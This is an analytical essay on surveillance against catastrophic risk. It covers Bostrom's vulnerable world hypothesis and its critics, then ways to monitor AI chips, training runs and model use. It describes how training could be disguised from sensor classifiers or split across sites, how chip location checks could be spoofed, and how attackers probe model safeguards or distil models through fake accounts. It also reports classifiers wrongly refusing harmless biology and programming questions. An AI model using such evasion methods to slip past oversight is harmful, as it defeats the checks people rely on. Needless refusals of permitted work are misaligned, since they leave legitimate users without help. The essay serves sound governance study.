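- No institution can reliably make states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

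He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom imagines an alternative history in which people can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that one is easy to set off. He cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, dismissed students start guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad discover it anyway. The government could confiscate batteries and ban glass production, but broken glass would lie around for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with the forbidden materials.

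Bostrom then considers what might stop such a catastrophe. Halting all invention would itself be a disaster. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Improving people's motives helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. Bostrom treats each tenfold range (one to ten people, ten to a hundred, and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so if the uncertainty spans three to six such ranges, the risk falls by only 5 to 10 per cent.

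That leaves preventive policing, in which the state can catch people while they are still preparing. Bostrom's example is the wearable monitor, which at his assumed price would cost about $1.1 trillion a year worldwide. He thinks it might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. In one of the safeguards he suggests, software sends anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see who is in it only if at least ten of them want an investigation.

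He argues that waiting for proof of the danger could be a mistake. A monitoring system would take years to build, while a scientific discovery might leave only days to react. A state might therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused.

This reasoning supports building the system only if several claims are true:

- some future technology will let individuals or small groups devastate civilisation;
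- controls on materials, and defences such as vaccines, will not be enough to stop them;
- their preparations will be visible, and slow enough for police to step in;
- the people in charge will use the system for this purpose and keep doing so;
- the system will prevent more harm than it causes.

Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He gives almost no detail about the harms of surveillance because he considers them already well known.

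Bostrom's argument is also narrow, favouring only the ability to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and that could devastate civilisation. He writes that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were "insignificantly small-scale" by that standard. Someone could therefore accept all his reasoning and still want a warrant rule for Section 702.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. He had seen no data showing that small groups were growing more destructive, and he quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend and noted that the heaviest weapons need large support teams. Past data cannot rule out a future black ball, since one invention could break the trend. Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that extreme but unlikely scenarios can also favour less government power, and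 that nobody has a good way of weighing them against Bostrom's.

### Looking for a thousand plotters

Whatever the technology, the authorities would have to find a few dangerous people in a very large population. Suppose that 1,000 out of 300 million people are plotters, and that an AI system detects 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. One scan would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have roughly a one in 300 chance of being a plotter.

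These error rates are probably optimistic, because real plotters are so rare that developers would have few examples to train or test the system on.

Follow-up checks could improve the result a great deal. Suppose each round of checking clears 99 per cent of the remaining innocent people but also mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the remaining plotters:

| Stage | Innocent people still suspected | Plotters still suspected | Plotters missed so far |
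|---|---|---|---|
| AI scan | 300,000 | 990 | 10 |
| One check | 3,000 | 940 | 60 |
| Two checks | 30 | 893 | 107 |

After two checks, about 97 per cent of the remaining suspects are plotters. But if the first check took 20 hours per person, it would occupy around 3,300 investigators for a year. The checks must also use new evidence, because a chemistry teacher whom the software flags for buying chemicals may look just as suspicious to an investigator who sees only the same purchases.

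Stopping 893 of 1,000 plotters would be a remarkable success against ordinary terrorism, but in Bostrom's scenario the remaining 107 could each destroy a city. Every check that protects innocent people gives some plotters another chance to escape. If the police instead detained everyone the AI flagged, they would still miss ten plotters, and they would hold about 300 innocent people for each plotter detained. That is about three times the ratio Bostrom imagines the public would accept after the loss of a few great cities.

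The same calculation gives a much better result for a targeted search. If 100 plotters were among 100,000 Americans in contact with terrorism suspects, the software would flag 99 plotters and about 100 innocent people. This supports the agencies' practice of starting from particular foreign targets, and it is a reason not to replace that practice with scans of everybody, even for someone who cares only about security.

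### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom warns that his own proposal carries serious risks. Total surveillance could protect despots or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and people might become timid if everything they did was on record. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused system would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", the danger that a later government would only have to switch it on.

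He suggests dividing control so that the system works only when several independent bodies agree, and each official sees only what the task requires. He also thinks a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. That is possible, but the project could equally give a later government a finished system, and the founders' good intentions would not bind their successors.

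Maxwell Tabarrok's reply to Bostrom, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), centres on tyranny. He argues that Bostrom shows what a global surveillance state could do but offers no mechanism to make it do so. In his view, such a state would have to crush dissent to survive and would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also hold back useful inventions that threatened its power. Some readers objected in the discussion below the essay that Bostrom had only analysed the possibility of such a state, not recommended it. They have a point, but the main question remains whether such a state could do more harm than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

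Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of humanity. That would be a terrible disaster, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas a permanent global tyranny would never end. Somebody who cares most about the long-term future could therefore reject total surveillance even if tyranny were much less likely than devastation.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarian rule can turn its victims against humanity. More policing would then enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to justify still more policing. His main example is a character in a novel, so this is a hypothesis rather than a finding. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the residual would raise the risk by only about as much as halving the residual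 would reduce it, so the cycle would have to repeat several times to change the overall picture.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned with how such powers spread. A government can give up its emergency powers once it has defeated a particular threat, but a risk is only a possibility of future harm, so officials may never be able to declare it over. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would decide what humanity needs protection from and confuse its own interests with everyone else's.

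### Watching materials instead of people

Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so governments have been able to monitor a few materials and facilities instead of everyone who studies physics. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no other group is believed to have ever had one.

He recommends starting with this kind of control in biology too, through measures such as tracking important materials and equipment and checking their buyers. But he thinks it can protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily. It fails if the ingredients are everywhere, as in his example of glass and batteries, and it weakens as knowledge comes to matter more than access to samples.

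Tabarrok prefers defences that require no monitoring, such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. One critic replied that these defences, by definition, could not stop a true black ball in time. That reply preserves Bostrom's logic but leaves open whether any real technology fits the definition. Tabarrok does accept that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies might reduce risk without a global surveillance state.

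Ćirković wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, so that governments can identify dangerous ones before anyone develops them. A good map could help keep controls narrow, though the most surprising inventions are also the hardest to map.

Sometimes the dangerous branch of research is fairly easy to see. Bostrom would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers because it could let a smaller plant produce material for a bomb, weakening the main barrier to making one. Tabarrok doubts that a ban would work well. He argues that companies that wanted the method for nuclear power would obey it, but North Korea would not.

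## Monitoring the chips and data centres that train AI

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Anyone can copy data, code or a finished model at almost no cost, but somebody has to make, ship and install every chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen factories could produce advanced chips in 2023, and three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated the business.

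The comparison with uranium is limited because the chips that train AI also forecast the weather, render films and run chatbots. Owning 10,000 of them therefore doesn't show that the owner is training AI. A monitor has to find out where the chips are, who is using them and for what, and each of the main proposals would provide only part of that information.

### How many chips a frontier model needs

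A standard estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. It uses two to process the token, multiplying by the parameter and adding the result to a running total, and about four to work backwards through the model and calculate how the parameter should change. Running a finished model takes only the first two.

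For a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, and the developer needs about 35,000 chips. The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the project uses 49 megawatts, as much as about 40,000 American homes.

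At the same speed, these are the numbers of chips that would reach various thresholds:

| Training compute | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^22 (monitoring threshold in one proposed treaty) | 3 |
| 10^25 (European Union) | 2,900 |
| 10^26 (California) | 29,000 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 (the example) | 35,000 |

The example is twelve times the EU threshold but only just above California's. Training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would put it below California's threshold and probably make the model only slightly worse. The formula is approximate. Many recent models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should count only the parameters in use.

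The table also shows how much the threshold affects privacy. A monitor looking for 29,000 chips can ignore nearly everyone. At a threshold of 10^22, it would have to look for single servers with eight chips, since one could reach the threshold in 36 days.

### Checking who rents the chips

Most AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies, which already keep customer records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring these companies to identify their customers, much as banks must. Microsoft had already suggested the idea, but Egan and Heim worked out how the US government might run such a scheme.

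Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator can estimate the number of operations from the chip-hours. The example project would be billed for 84 million chip-hours. The estimate is rough because a bill shows how long a customer had the chips, but not how much of their capacity it used. A provider would check the identity of any customer approaching the threshold, including its owners and key staff, and what it wanted the computing for. The provider would also keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

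These records would reveal the size and timing of a company's biggest projects, and perhaps who was paying for them. A competitor could learn a lot from knowing when a rival had started training its next model. But the provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over export controls, since a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They also suggested that the checks could stop an AI system from renting computers for itself.

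However, the scheme would miss some of the largest AI developers if it didn't cover companies that use their own data centres, a question Egan and Heim left open. A customer could also divide a project among several providers so that each saw only part of it. The providers would have to compare records to notice, and Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance on how to do this without breaking competition law.

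Customer checks now exist in a limited form. President Biden's 2023 order, which his successor revoked, called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. A new Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres with controlled chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. To comply, operators have to find out who owns their large customers.

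The rule is meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, a much narrower aim than overseeing frontier AI. A French or American company could rent enough chips to train a dangerous model, and the rule would not apply.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to disposal. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way. The registry would show how many chips each company had and when it bought them, but not how it used them. It remains a proposal, although analysts can already follow some of the trade through customs records.

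A registry entry can become false as soon as someone moves the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports, had no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale abroad (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

Location verification is meant to show roughly where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of where the chip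 is, because a busy network can also cause delay.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the report that made the case for this method, found it much less precise than GPS but harder to fool, and precise enough to enforce export controls. It estimated that the method would cost under $1 million over several years, using several dozen servers around the world. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, is more cautious. It favours the same method, backed by physical inspections, and predicts that the system would give investigators useful leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it calls the cost "non-trivial" and warns that supporters have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. One weakness, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that anyone who extracted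 a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, says the technique protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That is fair for individual users, because the chip's reply contains nothing about them. But the lack of user information also limits the technique's value to a monitor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China.

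Location verification is already in commercial use. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for government audits. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies specialising in AI) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the example project needs but a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. It also leaves Nvidia checking its own customers, which is a conflict of interest. To avoid this, CSET would have a certified third party run the servers.

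### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with the chips.

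Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways chips could be tracked under the draft law: inspections, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves. A signed statement is far weaker evidence than a signal, so the law's effect would depend on which of these the regulator accepted.

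In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

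By 9 December the House had included the Act in its final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the bill within days. The bill would also block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

Even if the Act passes, it would apply only to exports. It would help the government find smuggled chips but would not cover a project in Texas or Virginia.

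### What the Megaspeed affair shows

Much of the pressure for the Act comes from the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia technology. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026 and that Singapore was continuing its own investigation.

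On 8 December the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert restricted technology to China. It accuses Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and a former sales manager there. Prosecutors say the scheme diverted servers worth more than $2.5 billion.

These remain allegations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two men are fugitives. But a former contractor charged earlier in the case pleaded guilty in October. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) notes that prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals".

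If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips. That is more than the example project needs, though no published evidence shows that the chips went to one place or were used to train one model.

Prosecutors say the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to count after the real ones had been sent to China. A dummy could not have answered a signed challenge, so the case supports location verification over audits that only count equipment. It also shows why a monitor should not depend on sellers. Super Micro's compliance staff raised concerns, but Liaw allegedly pressed them to finish their review faster. A week before the indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips.

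Investigators also took around two years to get from the first inquiry to this indictment, enough time for seven consecutive 100-day training runs.

Reuters found in 2025 that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a smuggling route, but only if officials suspect the shipment beforehand.

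### Recognising training from a chip's sensors

A chip's power use and other physical signs might show whether it is training a model, which its location does not show. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it, but found in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested them against attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

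Researchers took nine readings, one second apart, from sensors built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, they trained models, ran finished models and did unrelated work such as rendering video and mining cryptocurrency. They disguised 421 of the 867 training runs in some way. They then used a classifier made of 400 decision trees to predict whether each chip was training a model.

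In each of five rounds, the researchers devised disguises that fooled the classifier, then retrained it on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. To measure how well it handled unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training examples and tested it on that family.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2 per cent correct |
| False alarms when the chip was not training | 3.1 per cent |
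| Unfamiliar disguises, on average | 95.2 per cent correct |
| Unfamiliar disguises using several chips together | at least 99.6 per cent detected |
| Unfamiliar disguises by someone who had studied the classifier | 43 to 87 per cent detected |

Training is difficult to disguise because it takes three times as much computing per token as running the model, and therefore much more energy. The 6 in the formula reflects this extra computing. A developer can slow training down or mix it with other work, but cannot skip the step that changes the parameters. For a frontier model, long delays would be very expensive.

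The results are good, but they come from machines with at most eight chips, while the example project has 35,000. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody can falsify the readings. This is reasonable when the suspect is a cloud customer, since the provider controls the machine. A company or government that owns the data centre could report false numbers unless the chips had protected sensors and signed their reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure mechanisms of this general kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and a further four years to spread widely enough.

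A provider with 100,000 lawful non-training jobs a day would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. These false alarms are less serious than they look, because a regulator looking for a frontier project could ignore any flag that did not involve thousands of chips for weeks. The regulator would still need other evidence to tell a secret project from a declared one, since training a model is usually legal.

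The readings show when a customer's chip is training and roughly how hard it is working, but they do not include the model, its data or its code. More detailed physical measurements might reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. Their method is still at the research stage, though the sensors it uses are on every recent Nvidia chip.

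### Repeating part of the declared work

A developer could also declare what its chips had done and let a verifier check. The developer would log every job and save copies of the model at intervals during training. The verifier would pick some of those intervals at random. For each one, it would start from the saved copy, repeat the training with the same data and see whether the result matched the next copy. Scher and Thiergart describe this as part of "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its declared jobs leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden job.

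A small number of random checks can detect frequent lies. If 10 per cent of a data centre's reported intervals were false and the verifier repeated 50 at random, the chance of missing every lie would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. Rarer lies are harder to find. If only 1 per cent of the intervals were false, 50 checks would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time, and the verifier would need about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

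For the example project, hiding 10 per cent of the work would free enough computing to train a separate model just above the EU threshold, but hiding 1 per cent would free far too little. So a verifier interested in large models could rely on a fairly small sample, provided it chose the intervals itself and the developer could not predict them.

Re-running training exposes more than any other method, because the verifier needs the code, the training data and copies of the unfinished model, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Researchers have published protocols for checking training records, but re-running is still only a proposal for frontier models. It also checks only the chips that the developer has declared, so it cannot replace a registry.

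### Reasons compute might be a poor target

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as the example would need 35,000 chips for 100 days now, about 3,900 in two years and about 430 in four. By then the computing needed would be far below the EU threshold. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would have to monitor many more organisations each time.

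This objection is strong against any plan to stop everyone from ever gaining a dangerous ability, but weaker against a plan for early warning, because the largest projects will probably still reach new abilities first. A few years' notice could be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences, but not if they treated the threshold as a permanent barrier.

A more awkward problem is that models can gain ability without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several routes, including further training of an existing model, transferring skills from a larger one and letting a model do more computing before it answers. The last happens while the model is running, which a training detector is meant to ignore. Some modern training also involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer rewards the good answers.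 The attempts are ordinary running of the model, so the simple formula and the sensors could both mislead.

A threshold for running models is possible, but it would cover popular chatbots as well as dangerous systems. A monitor would then learn more by looking at what people use the models for, but this would intrude far more on their privacy.

Training spread across several sites may be harder to detect. If the example project used seven sites with 5,000 chips each, none of them would look especially large. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think a monitor facing a determined government might have to watch even fairly small data centres. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models were at most 1 per cent of the size of the example model, and they do not show that the method would work efficiently for a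 frontier one.

Spreading training across many sites does not reduce the number of chips, so Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Spread-out training weakens methods that rely on finding one big site, such as satellite images or electricity records, and makes an accurate registry more important.

Legal authority is also uncertain. American export law mainly covers goods and technology that leave the country, but a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving anything across a border. The Commerce Department says its November rule aligns controls on remote access with the existing ones on physical shipments. Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide but also supports a law to provide "statutory authorization" for it, which suggests that the existing authority may be open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS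 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A future administration could rewrite it the same way.

No American law can give inspectors access to a data centre in a country that refuses them. Customers can also move to cloud companies in places with weaker rules. The power to withhold chips gives Washington some influence over those places, but only while they cannot get good chips elsewhere.

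### What would count as success

Nobody has yet shown that these methods can find a frontier project whose owner wants to hide it. A blind trial would be the most direct test. A government could pay a developer to train a model on several thousand chips at a few sites, without telling the monitors when or where. The people hiding the project would control the machines and know how the monitoring worked. The trial would also include data centres without a hidden project.

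The monitors would succeed if they identified the right sites before the training run crossed the threshold and wrongly accused few others. They would have to do this without tip-offs. Informants may well be the best way to find a real project, but their help would not show that the technical methods work.

A complete count of chips would provide a different kind of evidence, because the monitor could compare the number that factories had produced with the number it could locate. If the world had five million advanced chips, the example project would need 0.7 per cent of them, so a monitor that had lost track of 1 per cent could not rule the project out. To rule out a hidden project at the EU threshold, the monitor would have to account for more than 99.94 per cent of the chips.

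## Monitoring who uses the most capable models

The developer of a closed model sees every request and can keep a copy and pass it to the police. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of governing how people use models and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. That rating assumes a cooperative provider and users of low or moderate skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself.

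The developers wrote most of the current rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs in enough detail to follow a request through the system.

### One request, from login to police report

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which will look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. Only users Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. If a freelance security researcher finds a flaw in a hospital's booking software and asks Fable whether an attacker could really use it, Fable won't write an exploit to test it.

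Fable might route her question to a weaker model, so she applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. She shows a passport or other government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes her work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. As an individual, she can get only the lowest tier, which covers confirming that a flaw is real but not building attack tools.

When she sends the question, automated classifiers (AI systems trained to recognise misuse) check the exchange, and her tier affects what they block. No person needs to read it at this stage, but a human reviewer may if the classifiers flag it. Anthropic promises business customers in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that only a small group of approved reviewers can read exchanges, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

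How long the text survives depends on the account and on whether the software has flagged it. These periods come from that policy and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat on a personal account | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Personal chat that the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
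| Business use of the most capable models | Normally 30 days |
| Personal chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for a flagged personal chat | Up to 7 years |

A score can therefore outlast its conversation by five years, during which nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

If Anthropic decides that the researcher broke its rules, it can warn her, suspend her or close her account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of those appealed. The total number of wrongful bans is probably much lower than the 1.2 million you would get by applying that rate to all bans, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and many of the banned accounts may be fakes created in bulk.

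The last possibility is a report to the authorities. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find on their services. In the same six months Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that for threats of violence, both American and Canadian law allow a company to give officials personal information in an emergency but do not require it.

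OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025, when its software flagged a Canadian user's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had not gone to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, the user later killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and injured about 25. She also had a second account.

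OpenAI has since lowered its threshold and will now notify police of a credible threat even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Logic quotes the company as saying that it would refer the same account today. With a lower threshold, OpenAI will report more people like this user, but also more people who were venting or writing fiction.

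Reporting malicious activity is becoming less voluntary for Anthropic. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models. DW reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report any malicious activity.

### Vetted access for security and biology

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely. By contrast, OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its cyber tools after checking them, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. By the autumn, Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's, which is called Daybreak, looked much more alike.

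| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
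| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and some specialised cyber models |

OpenAI requires separate approval for its strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September they have had to log in with a hardware passkey, a physical device that is harder to steal than a password (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*).

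Anthropic vets members of its programme but still normally requires them to let it retain their data. It reasons that an approved user could misuse the models, or that someone else could get the user's password and do so.

Anthropic reviews every application for its top tier together with US officials, so the government already helps decide who gets access. But the company said in October that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which means that access to this security tool depends partly on how close an applicant is to the state.

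The biology programmes rely more on institutions. Fable sends questions about life-science research and development to a weaker model, and Anthropic has begun enrolling professionals, again with the US government, in a programme that gives them Mythos instead. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their affiliation and describe research that fits their institution's mission. The institution must name somebody to watch for insider threats, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. An independent biologist has no obvious way to get access. OpenAI runs separate vetting for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes managed access for such tools more generally.

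Legitimate users outside these programmes face wrongful refusals. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to delay Fable 5. The newer version fires 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and the cyber safeguards now interrupt programmers about 60 per cent less. These figures don't measure how much misuse gets through. Anthropic reports that neither its own testers nor outside ones found a critical way around Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

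### Misuse that no single request reveals

An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Each attempt may look like a harmless mistake, which is one reason Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep business customers' exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days.

Biology is especially hard to monitor because the same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a user who connected through American servers, with an automatically generated account, from a region Anthropic does not serve. Other requests came through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists with military ties. The researchers had disguised the purpose of their work, and Anthropic acted on the pattern of activity.

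The same problem arises with distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another. Suppose a rival wants a million answers from Claude in a month and spreads the work across 5,000 fake accounts. Each account would send fewer than seven questions a day, as an ordinary customer might. To catch the rival, Anthropic would have to notice that the accounts resembled one another, perhaps in their timing or range of topics, which would require records from all of them.

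Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can release the copied abilities without safeguards. It looks for distillers and has also made copying harder. New accounts that connect software to Fable 5.1 can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping Claude's recorded reasoning, a known way to extract that reasoning. The announcement gives no figure for how much distillation the company detects.

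Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, found it hard to accept logs being kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise in which the customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, Anthropic's software scans them, and any alert goes to the customer's staff. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal from this system.

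Both designs reduce what the developer's employees can see, though software still has to read everything. Anthropic's should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee. It is weaker when the customer is planning the misuse, because the customer receives the alert. Until the system is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible businesses use Fable with no retention. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, but the records that Anthropic considers necessary for finding the most sophisticated misuse do not exist.

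### What a conversation reveals, and who can obtain it

A search record might show that somebody looked up custody law, while a chatbot conversation may also describe the marriage, the drinking and the income, and include a draft of the letter to the lawyer. Investigators have to guess at the motive behind a search, but chatbot users often explain theirs to get a better answer.

Monitoring for misuse can expose abuses. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations. The company saw evidence of a large effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But a government that obtained similar logs of user requests could use them to find dissidents.

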